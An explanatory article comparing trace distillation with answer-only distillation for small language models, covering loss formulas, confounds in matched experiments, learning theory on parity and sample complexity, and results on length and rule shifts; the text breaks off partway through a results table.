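# Does training a small model on a large model's reasoning steps transfer to unseen domains better than training on final answers alone?

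## The two kinds of training and how transfer is measured

In knowledge distillation, developers train a small machine-learning model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. They use it with large language models, which generate text by predicting how it continues. These models are expensive to run, and a student with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can do part of the same work for much less. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the teacher generates prompts, reasoning traces and answers, and developers train the student on them. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

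Trace distillation trains the student to write the teacher's reasoning steps, called the trace, and then the answer. Answer-only distillation uses the same questions but trains the student to write only the answer. Traces are long, so training on them takes more compute. Whether they are worth the extra compute depends largely on how well the student handles problems unlike those in its training set, which researchers call transfer or out-of-distribution generalisation.

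### What the student learns to predict

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained to make these predictions and trains it further on questions paired with target texts. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to each target token, given the question and the earlier target tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise these probabilities.

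The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target. Since that probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. For a question q, a trace r and an answer a, trace distillation minimises

−log P(r, a | q) = −log P(r | q) − log P(a | r, q)

while answer-only distillation minimises

−log P(a | q).

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same two objectives for models trained from scratch on symbolic tasks. The split in the first line follows from the chain rule of probability and separates the ability to write suitable steps for a question from the ability to get the answer from those steps. Answer-only distillation trains the model to go directly from question to answer, which trace distillation never does because its targets always put a trace before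 the answer.

In distillation, the teacher writes r. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes a two-stage recipe. The teacher first writes a trace and an answer for each training question, and the developer keeps only the examples whose answer matches the known correct one. The student then trains on those examples. It gets the teacher's text but not the token probabilities, because these are often unavailable for proprietary models and because models from different families split text into different tokens.

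Ordinary fine-tuning gives every target token the same weight, so the answer contributes little to the loss when the trace is long. With a trace of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 5, the answer makes up about 0.5% of the supervised tokens, whereas in answer-only distillation it makes up all of them. If a student predicts the trace fairly well, with an average loss of 0.3 per token, but gives each correct answer token a probability of only 0.135 (a loss of 2), its chance of writing the correct answer after that trace is about 1 in 22,000. Yet its average loss over the whole target is 0.308, compared with 0.299 for a student that predicts the trace equally well and is certain of the right answer.

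*Balanced Thinking* (2026) describes this effect in models that reason about images, where the loss on the thinking can outweigh the loss on a wrong answer. In *DICE* (2025), the training targets for MATH, a set of competition problems, held about 135 rationale tokens for each answer token. Some recipes therefore give the answer tokens extra weight, so the answer may count for much more in one study of trace distillation than in another.

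### One problem, three targets

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with a short written solution and a separate final answer. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver has to find the total. A developer could build three quite different training targets from this problem, and the wording of those below is illustrative.

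| Target | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 72 |
| Worked solution | In May Natalia sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. Over both months she sold 48 + 24 = 72. Answer: 72 |
| Long trace | Okay, I need the total for two months. April is 48. May is half as many, so 24. Is 24 what they want? No, that is only May. So 48 + 24 = 72. Let me check: 72 − 48 = 24, and 24 is half of 48. That fits. Answer: 72 |

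The worked solution contains both calculations the problem needs. The long trace adds doubts, checks and, on harder problems, false starts and changes of method. It often runs to thousands of tokens and ends with a worked solution.

Training on worked solutions instead of bare answers already makes a large difference. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output the final answer without steps, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer student, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which scored 32.98% with bare answers and 60.20% with written steps on an augmented version of GSM8K. Neither experiment measures transfer, since the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and people wrote the solutions in GSM8K. But the gaps suggest how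 much a comparison could understate the effect of reasoning steps if its "no reasoning" condition still includes worked solutions.

In many studies, the responses used as the control still contain reasoning steps. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, built a control called "NoCoT" by deleting the thinking part of each response and keeping the step-by-step summary that followed it. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher respond to every prompt twice, with its reasoning mode off and on. For a calculus problem about a limit, the response with reasoning off works through the algebra in 1,417 characters, and the response with reasoning on reaches the same result in 11,225. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, use the similar label "No CoT" for fine-tuning without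 any chain of thought. Their control tests whether steps beat no steps, while the "NoCoT" control of Ren's group tests whether long exploration beats a short explanation, so the results need not agree.

### Four kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the training problems and the test problems. In the mildest kind, the task stays the same but the phrasing or layout changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the format of the question.

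Greater difficulty means a longer or harder version of the training task. *TextReg* (2026) provides a clear example, although it studies automatic prompt improvement rather than student training. In its puzzle, the solver is given the starting positions of several objects and a series of swaps, and must work out where one object ends up. Prompts are optimised on puzzles with three objects, then tested on puzzles with five and seven. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* instead varies the number of reasoning steps, training models on problems with two steps and testing them on problems with a different number.

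A new test set for the same skill takes its questions from a different source. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) train student models on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then test the models on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, which require the same skill but use different questions and texts.

The fourth kind is a new field, where the test covers a different subject from the training. Ren and colleagues train on mathematics alone and test on programming, graduate-level science and instruction following, among other things.

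Some tests do not fit a single kind. Li and colleagues also use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. It tests reading comprehension, as MuSiQue does, but with different texts and a different form of answer. Researchers also use the word "domain" loosely. *MathShikkha* (Ali and Hossain, 2026) trains student models on mathematics problems in Bangla and calls a second collection of Bangla mathematics problems "out-of-domain". Under the definitions above, that collection is a new test set for the same skill, and success on it would be little evidence of transfer to chemistry or code.

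### The teaching value of a trace

Li and colleagues give the comparison a precise form. Choose a student, a population of test problems D, and a score M such as the share of correct answers. Train the student once with traces and once on the same examples with the traces removed. The teaching value of the traces is then

V(D) = M(student trained with traces, on D) − M(student trained with traces removed, on D).

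The teaching value is specific to one student, one set of traces, one training recipe and one test distribution D. For the same pair of trained students, it can differ between the source task and each shifted test, even in sign, so no single figure gives the benefit of traces. In the definition by Li and colleagues, removing the trace leaves only a verified answer. In the experiments by Ren's and Boizard's groups, it leaves a worked solution, so the same subtraction measures the value of long exploration over a short explanation. That value could be close to zero even on a task where the steps matter a great deal.

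The subtraction isolates the effect of the trace only if the two runs are otherwise the same. Li and colleagues require the same questions, supporting texts, answer labels, starting student, optimiser settings, number of updates and schedule of examples, and the same templates apart from the trace. Ali and Hossain also hold fixed which tokens contribute to the loss, how the student generates its output at test time, and how the scoring program extracts and compares answers. Such matching is uncommon. By their account, most evidence for training on traces comes from comparing the resulting students with models that received no fine-tuning.

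Trace runs and answer-only runs often don't train on the same questions. The standard recipe discards every question the teacher gets wrong, so the trace run trains on fewer and probably easier questions unless the developer also drops those questions from the answer-only run. The main results of Li and colleagues do not meet their own standard for matching. Their student with unedited traces trained on 1,466 questions and their answer-only student on 4,000, so they present the results as comparisons of complete recipes. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) comes closer. Its runs shared base data, model and optimiser, but the trace runs had 27 or 48 (3–6%) more examples than the answer-only runs.

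Giving both formats the same number of updates can also bias the comparison against long traces. Ren and colleagues found that students trained on long traces often got worse on unfamiliar tasks before they improved, so a schedule long enough for short targets may stop trace distillation when performance is at its lowest. Boizard and colleagues kept the number of examples and the batch size equal but searched for the best learning rate, the size of each adjustment, separately for each format. This gives both formats a fair chance, but their settings are no longer identical.

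Two differences between the kinds of training are very hard to remove. The first is the number of supervised tokens. *DeGMatch* (2026) compares several selections of 10,000 mathematical examples that include reasoning traces, and their training text ranges from 34.9 million to 142.3 million tokens. The gap between traces and bare answers of a few tokens is much wider. A developer could give the answer-only student more questions or more passes over the data, but then the two students would differ in the questions they see or the number of updates they receive.

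The other is computation at test time. A student that has learned to write steps will normally write them in the test too, and each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. Ali and Hossain's trace students generated 15 to 52 times as many tokens as their answer-only students. A higher score may therefore reflect a lasting change in what the student can do, or just the extra computation during the test.

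V(D) is also harder to interpret when the student already writes traces before training. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four such models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on chemistry answers that contained an explanation but no separate trace. Ordinary fine-tuning could quickly stop the models from producing valid traces, even on mathematics and code. It also mattered whether the training text represented the missing trace with an empty thinking block or with no block at all. For such students, answer-only training withholds the teacher's steps and can also suppress the student's own, and V(D) includes both effects in the value of the trace. One of the four models is Qwen3-8B, the student in the main experiments of Li and colleagues.

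### Why the untrained student's score matters

Teaching value compares two trained students, so it cannot show whether either improved on the base model, meaning the student before the training under study. Suppose the base model scores 50% on a test, then 52% after trace distillation or 45% after answer-only distillation. The teaching value is 7 points, but only 2 of them are a gain over the base model. The other 5 are a loss that answer-only distillation caused and trace distillation avoided. If the trained students had scored 60% and 53%, the teaching value would still be 7 points, but the practical advice would be different because both kinds of training would be worth doing.

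Such losses are common. On the second Bangla collection, three of Ali and Hossain's four answer-only students scored below the base model, while trace distillation preserved or raised all four students' scores. But trace distillation can also lower scores. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated earlier mathematics experiments with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and added the base model's score, which the earlier work had left out. Distillation had lowered the student's score in most configurations, so the earlier ranking of teachers largely reflected how much each one had lowered it.

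Base models' scores can also mislead. Many researchers reserve the term "base model" for a model trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. *Position* (2025) argues that such a model may not be trying to give a correct answer, in which case a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning. To address this, Boizard and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt for untrained students and none for distilled ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuned mathematics models beat their base model by about 27% on average in direct tests, but that the gap nearly vanished after a procedure that controlled for familiarity with the test task. A gain over the base model may therefore consist mostly of learning what the test requires. Comparison with the answer-only run helps control for this, because its student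 has also practised the questions and the expected form of the answer.

Small differences between single runs are unreliable. Li and colleagues test with 1,000 questions each on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the 95% interval around each score is roughly six points wide. They use only 300 questions for QuALITY. When Ali and Hossain repeated one of their comparisons on the source task with a different random seed, the trace student trailed the answer-only student by 11.0 points instead of 2.1.

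## Why intermediate steps should help a learner generalise

Theorists have studied how many examples and how much computation a learner needs to find a rule from final answers alone, and how much intermediate steps reduce both. They compare training on bare answers, often a single symbol, with training on traces that contain only the steps the task requires, without doubts or false starts. The theory therefore gives little guidance on whether training on long, exploratory traces works better than training on short explanations.

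### Ten secret positions out of twenty

Suppose each question is a row of 20 random bits. The answer is the parity of the bits in ten secret positions, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which ten positions count, and there are 184,756 possible sets.

Answers alone contain enough information to identify the correct set of positions. A wrong set gives the right answer on half of all rows, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, and 30 examples will almost certainly leave only the correct one. Finding that set is still hard, because the learner gets no sign that it is close. A set with nine of the ten positions right matches the answers no more often than a random set does.

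If each example also includes a trace of running totals, the first entry is the bit in the first secret position, the second is the parity of the first two secret bits, and so on up to the tenth entry, which is the answer. The learner finds the first position by looking for the one bit among the 20 that equals the first entry in every example. The change from each entry to the next gives the value of the next secret bit, which the learner matches against the unused positions. In all, it checks at most 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 candidates.

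In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can compute parity without writing any steps. But if the network's memory is small and training passes over the data only a fixed number of times, the number of training examples needed to beat guessing grows exponentially with the number of secret positions. With running totals, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the row.

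Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, found a similar gap in the number of training updates. Any gradient-based method of limited numerical precision needs many updates without intermediate steps, but one update is enough with them if the training program supplies the correct earlier steps at each point. Supervised fine-tuning also uses this practice, called teacher forcing.

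The gap narrows when training repeats the same data many times. Wen and colleagues trained networks on rows of 20 bits with six secret positions. With running totals, the networks reached perfect accuracy after 5 passes over the data. Most also reached it from answers alone, but with up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples. A program that treated parity as a system of linear equations would need only slightly more than 20 examples and no intermediate steps, so the advantage of traces in this task depends on how the learner searches for the rule. The result is relevant to language models because they learn by many small adjustments, but parity is an extreme case because a partly correct rule does no better than guessing.

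Running totals help because each one depends on just two earlier items, the previous total and one bit. Written solutions to real problems may have some of the same structure. Wen and colleagues gave GSM8K problems to the language model Qwen2-7B and found that it concentrated its attention on fewer earlier tokens when the text included the written solution than when the answer followed directly. But they measured how an already trained model processes text and did not test transfer.

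### What the theorems guarantee

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result by modelling reasoning as one rule applied repeatedly. Each application takes the text so far and adds one symbol to the end. After T applications, the last symbol is the answer, and the symbols generated before it are the trace. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules and must predict answers with a small error.

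Their guarantees depend on the assumptions that one rule in the class generated all the training data without error, that the same rule applies at every step, and that the training and test questions come from the same distribution.

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the candidate rules can together produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed target error, a number of examples proportional to d × T is enough to learn from answers alone, and that some classes need that many. With traces, a number proportional to d × log T is enough. A trace of T symbols amounts to T solved examples of the same one-step rule. Without it, the learner has to allow for every path the hidden steps might have taken.

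Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, sharpened both results. The number of examples needed to learn from traces need not grow with T, while the number needed to learn from answers alone can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the class. So with answers alone, longer reasoning requires many more examples for some tasks and no more for others, and the theory does not show where a task such as school algebra falls in that range.

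If the class contains a finite number of rules, N, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough with or without traces. Parity is such a case, which is why 30 examples were enough to single out the true set. In these cases, traces help by reducing the computation needed to find a suitable rule. Joshi and colleagues proved this for linear threshold rules, which add up weighted bits and output 1 if the sum passes a cut-off. With traces, a standard method finds a suitable rule in time polynomial in the size of the problem. No method can do this from answers alone, assuming that certain small circuits are hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply.

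These bounds treat all traces alike, but some are far more informative than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured the difference by asking how easily a bad rule could pass for the true one. Call a rule bad if its answers are wrong on more than a share ε of questions. The information in the traces is then

I(ε) = the smallest value, over all bad rules, of −log P(the rule gives the true trace and the true answer).

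For a class of N rules and an acceptable chance of failure δ, the learner needs at most

(log N + log 1/δ) / I(ε)

examples. With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε), so the ratio I(ε)/ε indicates how many answer-only examples one example with a trace is worth.

With a million candidate rules, a target error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for answers alone is about 1,680 examples. If every bad rule gives a wrong trace on at least half of the questions, even when its answers are wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time, then I(ε) is at least 0.69 and 25 examples are enough. A trace that only restated the question would add nothing, because every rule would produce it.

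By this measure, the running totals in the parity problem add nothing either. A rule with one secret position wrong gives the right answer on exactly half of the rows, and on those rows all its totals are right too. Yet the traces reduce the search from 184,756 candidates to 155. Counting examples can therefore leave out much of the help that traces give a learner that searches by small adjustments.

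### Shortcuts that fit the answers

The usual explanation for why traces should help on unfamiliar problems is that they rule out shortcuts. Suppose every training problem resembles the one about Natalia, which says she sold some number of clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. A student could get every answer right by multiplying the first number by 1.5. If a test problem has her selling 48 clips in April and a third as many in May, this shortcut gives 72, but the correct total is 48 + 16 = 64.

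A student trained on worked solutions has to write 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72, and it can't produce those lines just by multiplying by 1.5. A language model's earlier training makes it likely that the student also connects dividing by 2 with the word "half". If it does, it can write 48 ÷ 3 = 16 in the new problem and then add correctly.

Any rule that fits both the reasoning traces and the answers also fits the answers alone, so adding traces can only narrow the set of possible rules. The remaining rules must also reproduce the process behind the answers, which is more likely to hold in an unseen domain than a coincidence in the training data is.

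Altabaa and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for test distributions that differ from the training distribution. A rule now counts as bad if it fails on the test distribution, and I(ε) measures how often such a rule's traces and answers match the true ones on the training distribution. Their example is a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. If the traces list the states and the training inputs are long enough to use every transition, the learner can recover the whole machine and run it correctly on inputs of any length.

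But under a distribution shift, the theorem no longer guarantees that enough examples will expose a bad rule. That guarantee holds when training and test questions come from the same distribution, because I(ε) is then never smaller than ε. Across two distributions, I(ε) can be zero. For example, a student that always divides by 2 and adds, whatever the wording, would fit every trace in the Natalia training set and still fail on "a third as many". Adding a few problems with other fractions would help, but adding more of the same kind would not.

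A smaller set of possible rules also doesn't guarantee that the student will learn a better one. Traces eliminate some rules that reach correct answers through different steps, and the student's architecture and earlier training influence which of the remaining rules it learns. The shortcut argument is therefore a reason to expect better transfer, not proof of it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that answer-only training encourages shortcuts. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* examines models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. When GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, learned six such steps from final answers alone, most of the training signal reached the first step and little reached the other five. The model also did no better than one without any steps. Both results are consistent with a shortcut that bypasses the later steps.

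### The cost of missing steps

If steps help by ruling out shortcuts, leaving some out should weaken the effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, derived a simple formula for the loss. Suppose that a student trained on complete traces produces every step correctly, and that leaving a step out of training lowers the probability of producing it to 1 − ε. With l steps missing, the student's accuracy is

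(1 − ε)^l.

For ε = 0.1, five missing steps leave an accuracy of 59% and ten leave 35%.

The formula assumes that only one sequence of steps leads to the answer and that the chance of producing each step does not depend on the others. Real problems usually have several valid solutions, and most steps use the results of earlier ones. A student that can supply a missing step from what it already knows would lose less than the formula predicts. The formula also excludes the case where every step is missing, so it does not compare partial traces with final answers alone.

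Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation of why traces narrow the gap between training and test problems. A trace for a long problem often contains the solution to a shorter one. For example, someone who finds the largest of 16 numbers by reading from left to right will have found the largest of the first 10 along the way. Training on traces for lists of 16 numbers therefore provides practice on lists of 10, which training on final answers alone does not. In their theorem, the difference between the training and test distributions shrinks in proportion to the share of test traces that appeared in training as the start of a longer trace.

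That share is tiny in practice. With 50 possible numbers, there are about 10^17 sequences of length 10, so ten million long training problems would cover about one in ten billion of them. Traces still brought large gains in their experiments on unfamiliar lengths, and this theorem cannot explain those gains. More plausibly, the networks learned a step they could apply to sequences they had never seen.

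### When the same steps apply elsewhere

How much such a step helps with new problems depends on whether they use it. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks made of a sequence of T operations, each chosen from D options. A learner can master all D^T possible tasks after training on about D × log(DT) of them, picked at random. With 10 options and 5 operations, their theorem requires 86 training tasks out of 100,000, allowing a 2% chance of failure and assuming unlimited examples of each training task.

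One experiment tested whether intermediate steps help a network generalise, using parity with two secret positions out of ten and treating each of the 45 possible pairs as a separate task. The prompt contained solved examples of a pair the network had never trained on. Without intermediate steps, the network scored only slightly above chance, however many pairs it had trained on. With them, its accuracy on new pairs was nearly perfect once it had trained on enough others.

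This is the closest the theory comes to transfer between tasks, but it has two important limits. The learner sees solved examples of the new task, including the steps, which a distilled student often does not. The new task also only recombines operations that occurred in training. If the training tasks are badly chosen, even training on nearly all of the D^T tasks may not be enough.

The second limit matters most for transfer to a new field. A student trained on mathematical traces may reuse algebra, or the habit of splitting a problem into cases, on a chemistry question that needs them. But those traces contain nothing about which chemical bonds will break. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect transfer when the two fields share operations, but not when the student lacks knowledge of the new field.

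The student also has to learn the step itself from a limited number of traces of limited length. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) derives when this succeeds in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each task is to estimate D unknown numbers from a set of data points. The teacher's trace shows K updates by gradient descent, which improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. The student learns to predict each estimate from the one before, then continues from its own estimates for more than K updates.

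If each task has more data points than unknowns, the student recovers the exact update rule once the number of training tasks multiplied by (K − 1) exceeds D, where K is the number of updates in each trace and D is the number of unknowns. The first update doesn't count because it always starts from zero, so it gives no information about how to use the current estimate. For 96 unknowns, the student needs more than 96 tasks with two-update traces, or more than 24 with five-update traces. Longer traces can replace additional tasks if their steps vary enough to be informative.

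This analysis shows that finite traces can teach a procedure that keeps working beyond their length. But it includes no student trained only on final answers for comparison, and its test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

### Errors along the trace

When the student in that model has too little trace data, its errors can grow in two ways. Each update may add to the existing error, so that the squared error grows with the square of the number of updates, or it may multiply the existing error, which then grows exponentially. If tasks have few data points, adding traces can move the student from additive to exponential error growth before its reasoning becomes stable. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues observed, although that dip occurred during training and the one in their model comes from changing the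 amount of data.

Small error rates per step compound over long traces. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and any wrong step ruins the answer, then the chance of a correct answer after T steps is p^T. With 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, that chance is about 61%. If a domain shift lowers the reliability of each step to 95%, it falls to about 8%. To match a student that answers directly and is right 30% of the time, a student writing 50 steps would need about 97.6% reliability per step.

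This is compatible with the theorems in which longer traces need few or no extra examples, because those theorems cover only questions like those in training. On such questions, each longer trace also provides more practice at the same step, so the learner can reach the higher reliability it needs. After a shift, nothing ensures that each step stays reliable enough. Teacher forcing makes this worse, because the student practises on the teacher's correct steps but has to continue from its own when tested.

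The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic for real traces, since a student that checks its work can catch some mistakes, and some wrong steps don't change the final answer. In the parity problem, for example, two wrong bits cancel out. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts an output as wrong if any token in its trace differs from the true trace, while Joshi and colleagues count only the final answer, as most tests of distilled students do.

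### Students that cannot fit the steps

Most of these guarantees assume that the student can reproduce the traces. That may not be true in distillation, where a larger model wrote them. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one rule the student could learn gets every answer right, but every rule it could learn gets every trace wrong. Training that minimises the number of wrong traces cannot distinguish a good rule from a bad one in this case, while training on answers alone can still find the good one. In less extreme cases, traces help if rules that give worse answers also do clearly worse on the traces.

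Ordinary fine-tuning is less strict than this example, because a student learns from every part of the trace it can predict. But a student too small to do the calculations may learn only the connecting phrases and copied numbers, and solve no more problems than before.

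## Reworded, longer and harder versions of the training task

Researchers can generate reworded, longer and harder problems with a program, so they know exactly how the test differs from the training. In most of these experiments, the reasoning steps come from a program or a model specially trained on the task rather than from a large general-purpose model, so the experiments are not quite distillation.

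### Problems of an unfamiliar length

Wang and colleagues trained students on three synthetic tasks to produce either the answer alone or a complete trace. In one task, the student must find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the most numbers one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the last. For the list 48, 49, 26, 47, the answer is 2. The trace gives, for each number in turn, the length of the longest such selection ending there (1 for 48, 2 for 49, 1 for 26 and 2 for 47), along with the greatest length so far.

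In path counting, the student gets a row of positions, some of them forbidden, and has to count the ways to reach the end in steps of one, two or three. For these two tasks, the student was a six-layer transformer trained from scratch. In the third task, the student has to infer linear equations from examples. For instance, if there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah, and 12 when there are 3, it has to work out that there are 18 condors when there are 5 cheetahs. The student for this task was Phi-3.5-mini, an existing small language model, and two versions of the test changed the number of variables and equations in different ways.

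| Task | Bare answers, training sizes | Bare answers, new sizes | Traces, training sizes | Traces, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Hidden equations, version 1 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hidden equations, version 2 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Students trained on traces scored much higher than answer-only students on every shifted test. In path counting and the subsequence task, they did so under stricter marking, which counted intermediate results as well as the final answer. But on the hidden equations, the answer-only students had not learned the source task well, so their low scores on new sizes only partly reflect a failure to transfer.

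For path counting and the subsequence task, the test length fell between two training lengths. The students trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10, or trained on rows of 20 and 40 positions and were tested on rows of 30. These results are evidence of interpolation, but they don't show that a student can generalize to traces longer than any in its training data.

Students trained only on final answers did poorly even at a new length within the training range. For ten different numbers in random order, the longest increasing subsequence has length 4 in about 44% of cases, so always answering 4 would probably have scored much better than their 14%. With ten million examples, the answer-only students were nearly perfect at the training lengths but still scored only about 30% at the new length. Students trained on complete traces reached 55% to 75% with between 1,000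 and 10,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues deleted steps at random from the training traces and found that students still did better at new lengths than those trained on answers alone if at least 70% of the steps remained. Keeping only 30% or 50% of the steps hurt performance at new lengths. A student trained on such traces probably learns to skip steps too, and then lacks the intermediate results it needs to continue.

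The order of the material in a trace also mattered. In the hidden-equation task, the full traces repeated the relevant variables and equations just before using them. When Wang and colleagues removed these reminders, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.13 on version 1 of the test and from 0.95 to 0.56 on version 2. Most of the traces' advantage over bare answers on version 1 therefore depended on these reminders.

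Earlier work by Dziri and colleagues found much less encouraging results on problems larger than any in the training data. According to *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023), models trained on detailed steps for small problems, such as multiplying two short numbers, could not solve larger ones. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that GPT-3 failed on larger problems whether or not its training included the steps. Training on steps can therefore make a student reliable within the range of lengths it was trained on without making it reliable on longer problems.

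### Logic puzzles with more people

The experiments by Xie and colleagues are the main evidence that training on answers alone can teach something transferable. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver reads one statement from each inhabitant and works out who is which. The puzzles get harder as the number of inhabitants grows from two to eight. The answer-only target listed each inhabitant's role, and the trace target put a program's step-by-step deduction before that list.

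The two students, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, trained on puzzles of one size and usually improved on other sizes too, including larger ones, even when trained only on final answers. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with about 1% before. Llama solved 87% of three-person puzzles after the same training. Xie and colleagues also found that the internal activations of the answer-only Llama students separated true conclusions about a puzzle from false ones far more clearly than before training.

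The form of the answer may explain much of this. An eight-person answer contains eight separate facts, so a partly correct rule gets some of them right, unlike in the parity problem. This explanation fits another experiment, in which Llama improved even when every training answer had at least one role wrong, presumably because it could still learn from the correct roles. GPT-4o mini, however, did not improve in a similar test with five-person puzzles.

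Training on reasoning steps still worked better when there was enough data. With 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini generally scored higher after training on steps than on answers alone. Two-person puzzles were the exception, because the model trained on steps sometimes kept repeating assumptions and never reached a conclusion. Llama struggled to learn from steps when it had 1,000 puzzles or fewer, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

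The students were also tested on altered versions of puzzles they had trained on. Unusual names or reordered statements lowered accuracy less than a change in what one of the people said. But when the instructions swapped the meanings of "knight" and "knave", so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. The logic was no harder, but the students kept using the old meanings, perhaps partly because ordinary language associates knights with honesty.

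### The claim that fine-tuning memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in other tasks and drew a much broader conclusion from it in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RL is reinforcement learning, which in their experiments rewarded a model for correct results.) One task was a card game in which the player combines four card values into a formula that equals 24. Under the instructions, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 respectively in the test.

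Suppose the cards are an ace, a three, a six and a king. If the king counts as 10, then (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 = 24 is a solution. If it counts as 13, the player needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. A student that ignores the new instruction will write the first formula and fail.

The other task was finding a route through city streets. Training instructions gave turns as compass directions, and test instructions used left and right. Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued training it with either supervised fine-tuning or outcome reward. In the text-only versions, more supervised fine-tuning lowered success under the new card rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, and the share of correct navigation steps from 80.8% to 1.3%. Outcome reward raised them to 15.0% and 91.8%.

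This was not a test of trace distillation. For the card game, the supervised target listed the cards, their values and a correct formula, without the search that leads to it. For navigation, it briefly described the current view and instruction, then gave the move. Ren and colleagues later gave the lack of long traces as one reason to doubt that the result holds for reasoning data.

To test whether their data was to blame, Chu and colleagues trained another student on card-game prompts that included failed attempts and feedback from a checker. It still got worse on the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from supervised fine-tuning itself. But the new data included neither reasoning traces nor different card rules, so adding either might still help. The card test also combined two shifts, because counting face cards as 11 to 13 changes the instructions and introduces numbers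 above 10, which the training never used.

### Renamed moves and varied prompts

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the two shifts separately, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The student models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For answer-only training, the target was a single move in Sokoban and a structured answer containing the formula in the card game.

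Some tests changed only the instructions. In Sokoban, the prompt gave "up", "down", "left" and "right" new names, such as the digits 1 to 4. In the card game, face cards counted as 5 or 7. Other tests made the problem harder with a larger grid, a second box, a fifth card or card values from 14 to 19. The table gives success rates for Qwen. "Varied prompts" means the instructions changed from one training example to the next.

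| Test | Bare answers | Bare answers, varied prompts | Traces | Traces, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sokoban**, as in training | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves renamed as digits | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
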